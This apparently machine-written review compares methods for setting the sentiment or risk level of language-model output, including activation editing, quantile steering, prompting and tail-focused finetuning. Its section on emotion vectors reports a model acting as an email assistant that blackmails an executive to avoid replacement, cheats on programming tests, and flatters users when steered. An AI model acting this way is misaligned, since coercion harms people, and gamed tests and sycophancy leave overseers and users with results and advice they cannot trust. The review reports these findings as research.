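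For each training prompt, the base model writes one answer and the reward model ArmoRM scores it. A small network learns to predict these scores from the hidden state at every token. It is trained with a form of temporal-difference learning, which mixes the real final score with the network's own predictions at later tokens. With the published setting of 0.9, the real score has a weight of about 14% in the target for a token 20 places from the end, and almost none 100 places from the end. In an answer of several hundred tokens, most of the network's predictions are therefore learned mainly from its other predictions. The larger of Gagne and Dayan's calibration errors came from the simplest form of temporal-difference learning.

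While the model writes, Pre-Control changes the hidden state by repeated small steps. If V(h) is the predicted score and τ the target, each step is

new h = h − s × the gradient of (V(h) − τ)²

where s is the step size. The gradient gives the direction in which the squared error rises fastest, so subtracting it reduces the error. If the prediction is 0.4 and the target is 0.6, the steps raise the prediction. If it is 0.8, they lower it. They shrink as the gap closes and stop when the prediction stays within 0.0001 of the target. To control several qualities at once, Pre-Control adds up their squared errors.

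A steering vector instead pushes by the same amount no matter how positive the text already is. The stopping rule also makes Pre-Control much less sensitive to its own setting, the step size. The success rate stayed between 6.5% and 7.0% when Zhang and colleagues varied the step size from 0.001 to 0.1.

### How often it hit the target

The tests used Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft. HelpSteer2, a set of general requests, has scores from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Code-UltraFeedback has scores on the same scale for five qualities of programming answers, including style and readability. Zhang and colleagues left out prompts whose unedited answers already matched the target, then measured how many answers to the remaining prompts reached it.

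| Model and task | Target scores | Prompting | Best other method | Pre-Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, general | 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Llama, general | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 6.6% |
| Llama, code | all 3 | 6.8% | 13.6% | 17.5% |
| Llama, code | all 2 | 6.1% | 16.7% | 30.7% |
| Phi, general | 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 | 5.2% | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Phi, general | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 5.2% | 8.7% | 9.1% |
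| Phi, code | all 3 | 9.5% | 18.9% | 26.2% |
| Phi, code | all 2 | 2.2% | 8.4% | 22.3% |

Pre-Control had the highest success rate in every row. Zhang and colleagues describe the gain as up to 5.1 times the best baseline, but that figure comes from comparing 30.7% with prompting's 6.1%. The next-best method for that target reached 16.7%, so Pre-Control's rate was higher by a factor of 1.8. The largest gain over the next-best method in the table is a factor of 2.7, for Phi with all the code scores at 2. The paper's appendix gives slightly different results for Phi on code, 24.1% and 24.8%.

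The comparison with Re-Control, an earlier method, comes closest to isolating the benefit of aiming for a target score. Re-Control also edits hidden states using a value function of the same size, but it pushes the score in one direction rather than toward a particular value. For Llama with all code scores at 2, Re-Control succeeded 6.6% of the time.

Matching five scores at once is a strict test. A method that hit each one independently 60% of the time would hit all five only 8% of the time. But the average distance from the target leads to a similar conclusion. For Llama on the first general target, the differences over the five scores added up to 2.19 without editing and 2.16 with it. For code with a target of all 2s, the total improved from 2.95 to 1.95, but that still leaves an average error of about 0.4 per score.

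The tests also lack a baseline for how often a second unsteered answer would hit the target. Every prompt had already produced one miss, and some would have produced a hit on a second try by chance. It is therefore hard to tell how much of an 8% success rate comes from the editing.

Repeated attempts helped. Zhang and colleagues showed the model its previous answer, asked the question again and edited the new answer. After three rounds, out of at most 519 test prompts, nearly 80 answers had reached the first general target and about 65 had reached the second. Editing took about 4.5 times as much computing time as ordinary generation, not counting the short training of the value function.

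Aiming at intermediate scores can also help map the trade-off between coherence and complexity. Zhang and colleagues aimed for scores in the gaps between the best answers they already had. They found 69 answers that no other answer beat on both qualities, compared with 45 from a grid search that took eight times as long.

One likely reason for the misses is that an edit to the hidden state could change the value function's prediction as intended while barely changing the word probabilities. Pre-Control edits only the last layer, so an edit affects later text only through its effect on the choice of the next word. Gagne and Dayan's method avoids this problem by adding each candidate word to the text and predicting the outcome from the resulting hidden state.

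### A target score and a target quantile

A target score is the same for every prompt, which suits a company that wants the same tone in every reply. But the score may be almost unreachable for some prompts, whereas a target quantile adjusts to each one.

A predicted distribution can serve either purpose. To aim at a score near −0.6, the sampler could weight each word by the share of its predicted endings that score between −0.65 and −0.55. That share can't be calculated from a predicted mean alone.

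The mean can also hide a miss. For any distribution of final scores,

average squared miss = (mean − target)² + variance

Zhang and colleagues state their goal as reducing the average squared miss, on the left-hand side, but each edit reduces only the first term on the right, the squared gap between the mean and the target. Suppose the user wants a neutral sentence, with a score of 0. Two invented prefixes, "The next train leaves at" and "I opened the letter and felt", both have a mean score of 0. The first term is therefore 0 for both, and Pre-Control would leave both unedited. The average squared miss would be 0.0008 for the train sentence but 0.81 for the letter sentence, because every ending of the letter sentence is about 0.9 away from the target.

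Pre-Control could intervene again after the next word. If the model continued with "sick", the predicted mean would drop to about −0.9 and the edits would push the rest of the sentence toward positive sentiment, which might change the mood abruptly. A predicted distribution would show before that word that none of the likely endings score near 0.

### Emotion vectors that change decisions

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic built vectors for 171 emotion words in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, on 100 topics. To make each emotion's vector, the researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token of each of its stories onward and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text.

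Adding these vectors changed the model's actions as well as its tone. In one test, the model played a company's email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22% of runs.

| Vector | Strength −0.05 | Strength 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 0% | 72% |
| Calm | 66% | 0% |

The blackmail tests used an earlier version of the model, because the final one recognised too often that it was in a test.

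The effects did not always grow with strength. Adding the "angry" vector raised the blackmail rate up to a strength of about 0.025, and then the rate fell. At 0.1, the model no longer acted strategically enough for blackmail and instead told the whole company about the affair. Measuring only the blackmail rate could make this drop look like better behaviour.

Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect did not depend simply on whether the emotion was positive or negative. In a separate test of how the model responds to doubtful beliefs and criticism, adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users when it should have challenged them. Subtracting those vectors made it harsher. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely disagreed, but the model steered with "loving" at 0.1 called the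 ability a "profound gift". Adding this vector to make replies warmer could therefore also make them less honest.

Steering may change a model's behavior without visibly changing the sentiment of its text. The researchers gave the model seven programming tasks with tests it could pass only by cheating. As they raised the strength of "desperate" from −0.1 to 0.1, the share of runs in which the model cheated rose from about 5% to 70%. In one example at 0.05, the model wrote code that worked only for the kind of number sequences used in the tests. Its reasoning showed no visible desperation, so a sentiment classifier that scored its words would have missed the change.

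These results concern the model's internal representation of emotions and how that representation affects its behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that the results do not show that the model feels anything.

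## How closely can a prompt or finetuning set the level?

A prompt usually moves the sentiment of a model's text in the requested direction, but often by much less than the user asked for. Finetuning can get closer to the target, especially when the target is a mix of sentiments across many texts, but it has to be repeated for each new base model. Most studies of these approaches set their targets as words, scores or shares of labels, while Gagne and Dayan's method uses quantiles of one prompt's possible endings, so the results can only be compared indirectly.

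### Ten levels of anger

In *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked models to answer questions at ten levels of anger, happiness and three other qualities. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers and picked the angrier or happier one, and an Elo algorithm, the kind used to rank chess players, turned these choices into ratings. "Let's work on this issue together" rated near the bottom for anger, "I'm quite upset about this" in the middle and "I won't tolerate this madness!" at the top. When people judged the same kind of pairs, their choices closely matched the ratings.

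Asking for ten levels with adverbs, from "extremely not angry" through "a little bit angry" to "extremely angry", worked poorly. Zhou and colleagues therefore tried 20 descriptions per quality on a separate set of questions and kept the sequence that worked best for each model. The table gives the average gap between the requested level and the mean rating of the answers, apparently in steps of the ten-level scale.

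| Wording | GPT-4, anger | GPT-4, happiness | Llama 2 70B, anger | Llama 2 70B, happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed adverbs | 1.00 | 1.76 | 2.02 | 2.29 |
| Chosen on other models | 0.85 | 1.25 | 1.49 | 0.96 |
| Chosen on the same model | 0.51 | 0.45 | 1.50 | 0.66 |

A prompt therefore needs calibrating, as the strength of a steering vector does, and the calibration may not work for another model. For one level of formality, the best description for GPT-4 was "Highly Inappropriate", while Llama 2 70B did best with a word for neutral. Once calibrated, prompts generally set the level at least as well as editing the model's activations. On Llama 2 13B, the gap for happiness was 0.32 with prompts and 1.68 with activation edits.

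These gaps apply to averages. GPT-4's answers to different questions at the same setting had a standard deviation of about 1.0 levels for anger and 1.3 for happiness, so a single answer was often a full level away from the request even when the average was close.

### Requests that fall short

Later studies found that models avoid strong emotions, especially negative ones. In *Don't Get Too Excited*, Fazzi, Hinge and colleagues (2025) gave 12 open models a character to play and a mood described in words, with five levels from "very negative" to "very positive". The rank correlation between requested and measured valence ranged from 0.15 for the weakest model to 0.78 for the strongest, and the text tended to be more positive than requested. When the four best models held longer conversations, their replies were often more than two levels too positive if the requested mood was negative.

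The prompt's effect also weakened over time. Fazzi and colleagues had the same model play a very cheerful speaker and a very unhappy one, who talked to each other for 20 rounds. The gap between their valence scores shrank from 2.0 to 0.2 with Llama 3, but only from 1.9 to 1.4 with Mistral. The original instruction was still in the prefix, but so were many lines from the other speaker.

A small experiment in *SENSESHIFT* (2026) found the same compression in stories by GPT-4o mini. Asking for a "very negative" ending instead of a "negative" one made little difference. The scores shifted toward positive, and few endings reached either extreme.

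Replacing words with numbers may not help. In *GPT's Devastated and LLaMA's Content*, Choudhury, Kumar and Martin (2025) described emotions to GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B as ordinary words, emojis, numbers from −5 to 5, or the same scales in words such as "high" and "very low". Participants saw an emotion in one of these formats and chose the best of four sentences, each written from a different format. With GPT-4, people who saw an emotion word picked the sentence written from that word 61.9% of the time, against 25% by chance. The figure was 52.0% for scales in words and much lower for numbers. However, participants may have found the numbers as hard to interpret as the models did.

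Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, measured the shortfall on a scale from −1 to 1. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to accept a target valence written as a tag in the prompt. For each target, the untrained model wrote several candidate replies, and a separate network scored them. Kim and Khalid then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies, to make the reply closer to the target more likely relative to the other.

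They summarised the result as the slope of achieved valence against requested valence, which is 1 if the achieved valence rises by as much as the request. The trained model's slope was 0.26, and a request for the maximum valence of 1 produced an average of only 0.19. The correlation between request and result was 0.94, which on its own would make the control look excellent, but correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is.

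Kim and Khalid attribute most of the problem to the candidate replies. The most extreme reply in each set had an average valence of only about 0.22 in either direction, so training could not teach the model to prefer strong emotion. When they spread the training targets evenly over the scale, sampled at a higher temperature and drew 16 candidates per prompt, the slope rose to 0.40. For a hopeful headline about autism and a target of 0.44, the original model's reply included "a very encouraging development" and scored 0.23. The new model's reply began "I'm thrilled to hear about" and scored 0.37.

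A user can correct for a shallow slope by exaggerating the request, but only within the range the model reaches. No exaggeration would have brought the original version to an average of 0.5.

Kim and Khalid suggest steered decoding as one way to obtain more extreme candidates, and a quantile sampler would suit this purpose. Among 16 ordinary replies, there is a 44% chance that none falls in the upper 5% of the prompt's replies. With accurate predictions and α at 0.05, all 16 replies would fall in that range. But if even those replies are mild, quantile steering at that level will supply only mild candidates.

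Training can also push the intensity too far. Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026), in *TEMPER*, finetuned Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite maths problems emotionally without changing the quantities. A weight in the training loss controls how strongly the model's hidden state must match that of an emotion classifier. Human ratings of intensity, out of 10, barely moved until the weight was very large:

| Weight | Intensity | Rewrites that kept all the quantities |
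|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5.6 | 98.7% |
| 4 | 5.0 | 98.0% |
| 100 | 6.7 | 66.5% |
| 400 | 8.1 | 0.2% |

Once the emotion was clearly stronger, many of the rewritten problems were useless. The weight is also fixed during training, so each level of intensity requires a separate finetuned model.

### One text or many

If a user asks for a valence of 0.3, a single text meets the request if it scores about 0.3, but a collection can average 0.3 even if no text in it scores near 0.3. A company that wants a steady tone needs each reply to score close to the target, while someone generating varied test data may want a particular spread of scores.

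For a single text, a model can write a draft, have a program measure it, and revise. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) tested this on reading difficulty. With a single prompt and no revision, 68% to 79% of samples missed the requested band. With measurement and revision, gpt-5-mini hit the band 92.5% of the time, deepseek-v3.2 95.0% and grok-4.1-fast 98.8%, after fewer than two rounds of editing on average.

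The same loop could use a sentiment classifier. To aim below a prompt's 5% quantile, the user would first estimate the threshold from a sample of ordinary drafts. The revised text would score in the right range, but it would not be a random draw from the base model's lower tail. For example, the revisions would all pass the test even if the model made every text sadder by adding a funeral.

A revision can also change properties that nobody asked to change, and a sentiment score alone would not reveal this. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite texts to alter their reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary or length, and measured all four properties before and after. In the best model's rewrites, a median of about 72% of the movement was in unrequested directions. More detailed prompts helped little. Choosing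 the best of many attempts and finetuning by reinforcement learning helped more, but neither removed the side effects.

Hitting a target over many outputs is a different problem. *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (2026) asked models to answer a set percentage of questions correctly. When asked for 80% of their normal accuracy, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at their usual level, but by 40% their accuracy had collapsed. Claude missed its targets by an average of 23.8 percentage points, while a finetuned model with a built-in accuracy setting missed by 1.9.

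Accuracy differs from sentiment, but the difficulty probably carries over. If a model writes each answer separately, an instruction to be right 80% of the time doesn't determine whether this answer should be wrong. To follow the instruction, the model would have to choose at random each time, with the correct odds.

### Training on ranked groups

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, finetuned a model to recognise how highly a text ranks, so that a user could ask for a rank directly. Their base model for sentiment was GPT-2 large, the same one that Gagne and Dayan used. The training works as follows:

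1. The model continues a large set of prompts. A sentiment classifier scores the results, which go into a pool.
2. A program sorts the pool by score and cuts it into five equal groups.
3. Each group gets its own special token, which the program puts in front of the prompt.
4. The model trains to predict each text from its prompt and group token.
5. The model writes new continuations with the top group's token. These join the pool, and the process repeats from step 2.

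Step 4 also penalises the model for drifting from the original GPT-2. For each text, training tries to increase

log p(text | prompt, group token) − β × (sum of the KL divergences at each word)

where β sets the size of the penalty. Each divergence compares the original model's next-word probabilities with the new model's. After training, the user puts the top group's token before a prompt, and the model writes normally.

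Lu and colleagues tested the method on neutral prompts and on prompts that GPT-2 usually continued negatively. They compared it with Liu and colleagues' expert and anti-expert method and with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger GPT-2 model predicts the text, so a lower value suggests more natural writing.

| Method | Positive after negative prompts | Positive after neutral prompts | Perplexity |
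|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 0% | 50.0% | 11.4 |
| Liu and colleagues | 36.4% | 94.5% | 25.8 |
| PPO | 43.1% | 94.1% | 15.2 |
| Lu and colleagues | 46.6% | 95.0% | 14.5 |

When the aim was negative text, the new method cut the share of positive continuations after positive prompts from 99.1% to 27.5%, while PPO cut it to 32.2%. Human raters also preferred the new method to PPO on sentiment, judging its text more positive in 16% of comparisons and less positive in 6%.

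These figures show good control over direction, but they don't measure control over the level. One could in principle use the five tokens to request five levels, but Lu and colleagues evaluated only the top one.

The groups also differ from Gagne and Dayan's quantiles because they are taken from the whole pool of texts, not from each prompt separately. Suppose half the texts in a pool complete the invented prefix "The next train leaves at" and half complete another, "I opened the letter and felt". If half of the letter endings are very negative, the other half are very positive, and the train endings fall in between, then the lowest fifth of the pool contains only letter endings. If a user combined that group's token with the train prefix, the model would have no training example of that combination.

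The meaning of each group also shifts during training. The model keeps adding texts it wrote with the top token to the pool, so the pool becomes more positive and the cut-off for the top fifth rises. By the end, "top fifth" no longer refers to the original GPT-2's output. This helps when the goal is to remove negative text, but it makes the tokens unreliable as a measuring scale.

A modified version could match Gagne and Dayan's definition. The original GPT-2 would write many drafts for each prompt, and the program would sort each prompt's drafts into groups separately. If the model learned each group perfectly and there were no KL penalty, the lowest token would reproduce the ideal steered distribution with α at 0.2. The middle tokens would cover bands such as the 20% to 40% range, which the published quantile method doesn't offer. This version would need many more drafts, especially for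 the rarest levels.

### Finetuning to a stated average

A user may instead want a property to hold in a certain share of all outputs. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, specify such shares directly and look for the distribution that satisfies them with the smallest KL divergence from the base model. A theorem they take from Csiszár and Shields (2004) shows that this distribution is the exponential tilt described earlier, with a measure f of the property in place of the sentiment score. The tilt multiplies each text's probability by exp(λ × f) and rescales, and λ controls the average of f.

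In one experiment, a version of GPT-2 finetuned on Wikipedia biographies wrote about women 7.4% of the time, against a target of 50%. Let f be 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 otherwise. To make the two groups equally common, the probability of each biography of a woman must rise by a factor of 12.5 (0.926/0.074) relative to the others, so λ is ln 12.5, or about 2.5. The reweighted distribution has a KL divergence of 0.65 nats from the original. Relative probabilities within each group don't change.

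To control several properties at once, Khalifa and colleagues take a large sample of the base model's texts and adjust the values of λ, which set each text's weight, until the weighted average of each property matches its target.

This defines the right probability for every complete text but gives no direct way to generate one. Khalifa and colleagues therefore train a second model to approximate the target. They draw texts from a sampling model, weight each text by the ratio of its target probability to its probability under the sampling model, and train the second model to raise the likelihood of each text in proportion to its weight. Whenever the trained model gets closer to the target than the sampling model is, it replaces the sampling model.

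The trained model wrote about women 36.7% of the time, short of the 50% target. Another test aimed to raise biographies in science and art to 40% each and reduce those in business and sport to 10% each. Rare kinds of text were the hardest to increase, with science rising from 1.5% to 20.1% and art from 10.9% to 31.6%. Business and sport ended at 10.2% and 11.9%.

If every text must have a property, such as being very positive, the target distribution removes the texts that lack it and rescales the probabilities of the rest. When the property is an end score at or below q and the model writes from one fixed prompt, this target is again Gagne and Dayan's ideal steered distribution.

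Staying close to this distribution also keeps the text varied. Khalifa and colleagues trained a model for "very positive" text with an earlier reinforcement-learning method that used a KL penalty. In 10,000 samples, the model wrote "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" 4,418 times, and every copy satisfied the classifier. Each example they list for their own method appeared once.

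The same formula can set the whole distribution of sentiment. Suppose a model's texts are 60% neutral, 30% positive and 10% negative, and the user wants equal thirds. Each text's weight is its group's target share divided by that group's current share, which gives 0.56 for neutral texts, 1.11 for positive and 3.33 for negative. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the original is only 0.24 nats.

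### A third of each

Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, tested this kind of target on four models from the Llama and Qwen families. They asked the models about the mood of people in 14 occupations, using 100 differently worded prompts for each occupation. The target for every occupation was one third positive answers, one third neutral and one third negative.

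One finetuning method adds a special token for each sentiment. A KL loss trains the model to give each token the target probability of one third. A second loss, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), uses separate examples of good and bad answers to teach the model to write text that fits the token. To answer, the model draws one of these tokens at random, then writes the text.

The comparison also included the models given no target, a prompt that stated the target shares, ordinary finetuning on answers in the target proportions, and DPO. The score is the average gap between the observed and target shares of the three sentiments. A model that always gives the same sentiment scores 0.444. Even perfect random sampling would average about 0.04 because each test has only 100 answers.

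| Model | No target | Target in prompt | Ordinary finetuning | DPO | KL and KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.405 | 0.444 | 0.162 | 0.364 | 0.114 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.287 | 0.443 | 0.099 | 0.270 | 0.075 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.159 | 0.435 | 0.236 | 0.394 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.269 | 0.341 | 0.231 | 0.314 | 0.182 |

Stating the target in the prompt made the results worse for every model. Qwen2.5 7B then gave only one sentiment per occupation. This fits the idea that a model answering one prompt at a time has no good way to follow an instruction about the whole set of answers.

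DPO also did badly. Jiang and colleagues explain that it pushes a model toward the single best answer, which conflicts with producing several kinds of answer in fixed proportions. When the target was an even split between men and women, each of the four models trained with DPO always chose the same gender for a given occupation.

The new method had the lowest error for three of the four models, but Llama 3.1 8B had a lower error with no target. The KTO loss contributed little to sentiment control. Removing it slightly lowered the error, to 0.09 for the larger Qwen model and 0.07 for the smaller one. Without the KL loss, the larger model's error rose to 0.36, while the smaller model's was 0.07.

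The task changed the ranking of the prompts. When the four models wrote short stories about a working day, stating the shares in the prompt reduced the sentiment error for all of them, to between 0.25 and 0.33. The new method's error was between 0.13 and 0.32, with almost no advantage over the prompt for Qwen2.5 7B. Another language model judged the sentiment of the stories.

Jiang and colleagues left out a simple alternative, in which a program draws "positive", "neutral" or "negative" with equal odds and puts that word in the prompt. The odds would be exact, and the remaining error would come only from texts that did not match their label. This would also work for models whose weights are not available, and a user could change the proportions without retraining. With Jiang and colleagues' finetuned models, a user could also draw the sentiment token outside the model, with any odds.

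A target of equal thirds is still coarse, because a model could meet it perfectly without writing anything extreme. To target quantiles, the program could draw α or a band at random for each text and pass it to Gagne and Dayan's sampler.

### Choosing an approach

None of these studies tested prompting, finetuning and quantile steering on the same prompts, and Gagne and Dayan did not report how often their sentences hit the target. The published numbers therefore aren't enough to rank the approaches by precision, but they do show what each one can target and what its drawbacks are.

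| Approach | Target | Computation when writing | To change the level | Access to the model | For a new base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | a word or number | almost no extra | edit the prompt | text only | test the wording again |
| Draft and revise | a score or band | one or more extra drafts | change the target | text only | probably little work |
| Discard drafts | a quantile for the prompt | 20 drafts on average at α = 0.05 | change the threshold | text only | sample new drafts |
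| Ranked groups | a fifth of a pool | one extra token | choose another token (untested) | weights | finetune again |
| Stated average | a share of all outputs | no extra | finetune again | weights | finetune again |
| Sentiment tokens | shares of labels | one extra token | finetune again or draw the token outside | weights | finetune again |
| Quantile steering | a quantile for the prompt | up to 50 passes per word | change α | hidden states and word probabilities | train a new quantile model |

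Drafting and revising is the most promising way to produce a single text with a chosen sentiment score, because it worked on three recent models and needs no training. A prompt alone is enough when only the direction of the sentiment matters. The safest way to get texts from the lowest-scoring 5% of a prompt's outputs is to generate many drafts and discard those that score too high, since the final check uses the real score and the remaining texts are true samples from that tail.

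Finetuning can save compute when someone needs many texts at the same level. Suppose that training a model to write from the lower 5% takes as much compute as writing a million drafts. Discarding uses 20 drafts for each text kept, and the finetuned model uses one, so finetuning saves 19 drafts per text and makes up for the training after about 53,000 texts. A user who often changes the level, or who moves to a new base model every few months, may never reach that number. Quantile steering avoids retraining for each level but adds computation to every word.

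A prompt can also reduce the number of drafts that have to be discarded. Suppose 5% of drafts from the original prompt score below the threshold, but 50% do after the user adds "Write something gloomy". The user then needs an average of two drafts for each text kept, instead of 20. The kept texts would be typical of the gloomy prompt, so they might mention rain and funerals too often. If the model's word probabilities are available, the user can correct for this by weighting each text by its probability under the original prompt divided by its probability under the gloomy one. If many texts have tiny weights, the two prompts produce texts that are too different, and the user loses most of the benefit of needing fewer drafts.

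## Can tail-based training and decoding make a model avoid its worst outputs?

Gagne and Dayan suggested steering text away from the lower tail, for example with a toxicity score in place of sentiment, but did not test this. They expected the quantile predictions to work for toxicity because the predictions had worked for emotions such as anxiety, for which most sentences also score near zero. Other researchers have since improved models' worst outputs by training on the lowest-scoring ones or by penalising risky candidates as the model writes, often with little loss in the average. But the training studies reach only about the worst tenth of outputs, and a one-in-a-thousand disaster is much rarer than that.

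Toxicity also needs a different kind of threshold from sentiment. Suppose 20% of the likely answers to one prompt are toxic, and none of the answers to another are. Removing the worst 5% for each prompt would discard harmless answers to the second, while about 16% of the remaining answers to the first would still be toxic. A fixed toxicity score would work better as the threshold, and a quantile model could still estimate, for each word, the share of possible endings beyond that score.

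### Why a good average is not enough

Reinforcement learning usually trains a language model to maximise its average reward, so many good answers can make up for a terrible one. Suppose that 99 of one model's 100 answers score 1 and the other scores −20, while another model's answers all score 0.7. The first model has the higher average, 0.79, so ordinary training would select it. Its CVaR (the average score of the worst share α of answers) is −3.2 when α is 0.05, compared with 0.7 for the second model.

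In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) make this objection to safety training that limits only the average harmfulness score. They instead propose training on the low-scoring outputs.

### Training on the worst share of a batch

Chaudhary and colleagues finetuned GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively and to continue offensive online text without toxicity. They began with a version already finetuned on positive or non-toxic examples. In each round, the model continues a batch of prompts and a scorer rates the results. The first rounds train on the whole batch, and later rounds train on a steadily shrinking share of it, until only the lowest-scoring fraction α is used. This gives the model enough successful examples to learn from before training concentrates on its failures.

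The table shows average scores on the hardest test prompts. Higher scores are better. Perplexity measures how poorly each model predicts a fixed set of positive reviews. *Quark* is the finetuning method that uses ranked groups, shown here with the larger GPT-2 model from the Quark paper.

| Method | Film reviews | Jigsaw comments | RealToxicityPrompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 | 44.0 |
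| *Quark* | −2.01 | 1.52 | 2.59 | not given |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | −1.16 | 1.69 | 2.56 | 44.3 |
| Training on the worst share | −0.44 | 2.06 | 2.83 | 47.4 |

The gain on film reviews is uncertain because scores varied across the three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51 for the last two methods. The toxicity results were much more stable. In a single run with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, training on the worst share raised the film review score from −1.51 to −1.11.

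Chaudhary and colleagues report that their method achieved a higher average reward over all prompts than ordinary reinforcement learning, perhaps because easy prompts leave little room for improvement. However, the language got worse. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76, but it also raised perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. Some high-scoring text made little sense. For example, after a review that called a film awful and its plot stupid, and then began a sentence with "The acting", the finetuned model continued "was fantastic and I loved".

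These results mostly concern difficult prompts. Each continuation in a batch has its own prompt, so the lowest-scoring share is mostly replies to hostile or gloomy openings. The test also averages over prompts with very low scores, so it shows that the model usually handles such prompts better, but not how often an ordinary prompt leads to a terrible continuation.

### One model with an adjustable risk level

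Chaudhary and colleagues' method needs a new model for each α. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one model that takes α as an input. Like Gagne and Dayan, they define the tail separately for each prompt, which they do by sampling 32 answers to it.

Instead of sorting the answers, a small network predicts a threshold, η, from the prompt and α. It relies on another formula for CVaR:

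CVaR = the highest possible value of η − (average shortfall below η) / α

An answer's shortfall is how far its score falls below η, or zero if it doesn't. Suppose α is 0.25 and the answers are the five equally likely endings used earlier, with scores of −0.9, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. With η at −0.2, only the worst ending falls short, by 0.7, so the average shortfall is 0.14. The formula then gives −0.2 − 0.14/0.25 = −0.76, which is the CVaR. Moving η to −0.9 or 0.1 gives lower values, −0.90 and −0.94 respectively.

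The η that maximises this formula is the α quantile, and maximising the formula is equivalent to minimising Gagne and Dayan's quantile loss without the smoothing. The threshold network is therefore a quantile model that takes only the prompt as input and predicts one quantile at a time. Its target changes during training because the language model's answers keep changing.

Each training round works as follows:

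1. Draw eight prompts and give each a random α of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.
2. Generate 32 answers to each prompt at that risk level and score them, including a penalty for drifting from the original model.
3. Predict the threshold for each prompt.
4. Give each answer a value of η minus its shortfall divided by α.
5. Update the language model to favour answers with higher values, and update the threshold network.

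All answers above the threshold get the same value, however good they are. When α is 0.1, each point below the threshold lowers an answer's value by ten points. Liu and colleagues prove that the procedure converges to a point where small changes no longer help, which may not be the best possible model.

Liu and colleagues compared two ways of telling the language model which α to use. The simpler one states α and its meaning in the prompt. The other adds five small sets of adjustments to the parameters of the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. A small network converts α into the proportions in which to blend these adjustments. This adds about 1% to the number of parameters. The second method generally worked better, even though they had trained the prompt version too.

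The main tests used Pythia-70M, an open model with only 70 million parameters. For each prompt, Liu and colleagues generated 64 answers and averaged the scores of the worst 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. None of these levels had appeared in training. They measured harmlessness with a safety model's score and positive sentiment as a probability.

| Model | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Positive sentiment, worst 20% | Positive sentiment, worst 80% |
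|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not finetuned | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Not finetuned, α in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Finetuned at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Finetuned at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Separate model for each level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The adjustable model performed almost as well as a separate model for each level. In a third test, it cut the average toxicity of the worst 20% of outputs from 0.460 to 0.105, while the separate model reached 0.104. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it raised the harmlessness score of the worst 20% from −2.70 to 8.68. Stating α in the prompt without finetuning raised the score to only 1.10.

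For sentiment, the more cautious model, finetuned at α = 0.1, scored 0.37 higher on the worst 20% of outputs than the model finetuned at α = 0.9, but 0.10 lower on the worst 80%. For harmlessness, the more cautious model did better on both measures. It was also within 0.06 of the adjustable model at every level tested, so making α adjustable added almost nothing for harmlessness.

Blending the word scores of two models finetuned at neighbouring levels was less effective, with a harmlessness of 7.20 for the worst 20%. Liu and colleagues explain that blending can't recover an answer that both models rarely give. Suppose one model gives a very safe answer 98% of the time, another gives an unsafe answer 98% of the time, and each gives a balanced answer 1% of the time. An equal blend gives the balanced answer only about 5% of the time.

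Changing α alters the adjustable model's behaviour. When Liu and colleagues raised α from 0.16 to 0.46 and kept measuring the worst 20%, harmlessness fell from 8.55 to 6.12. Because a user could also raise α to make a model less careful, Liu and colleagues recommend restricting its range in sensitive uses. How to choose α remains an open problem. They suggest estimating it from people's decisions, as Gagne and Dayan did with choices in the two-step task.

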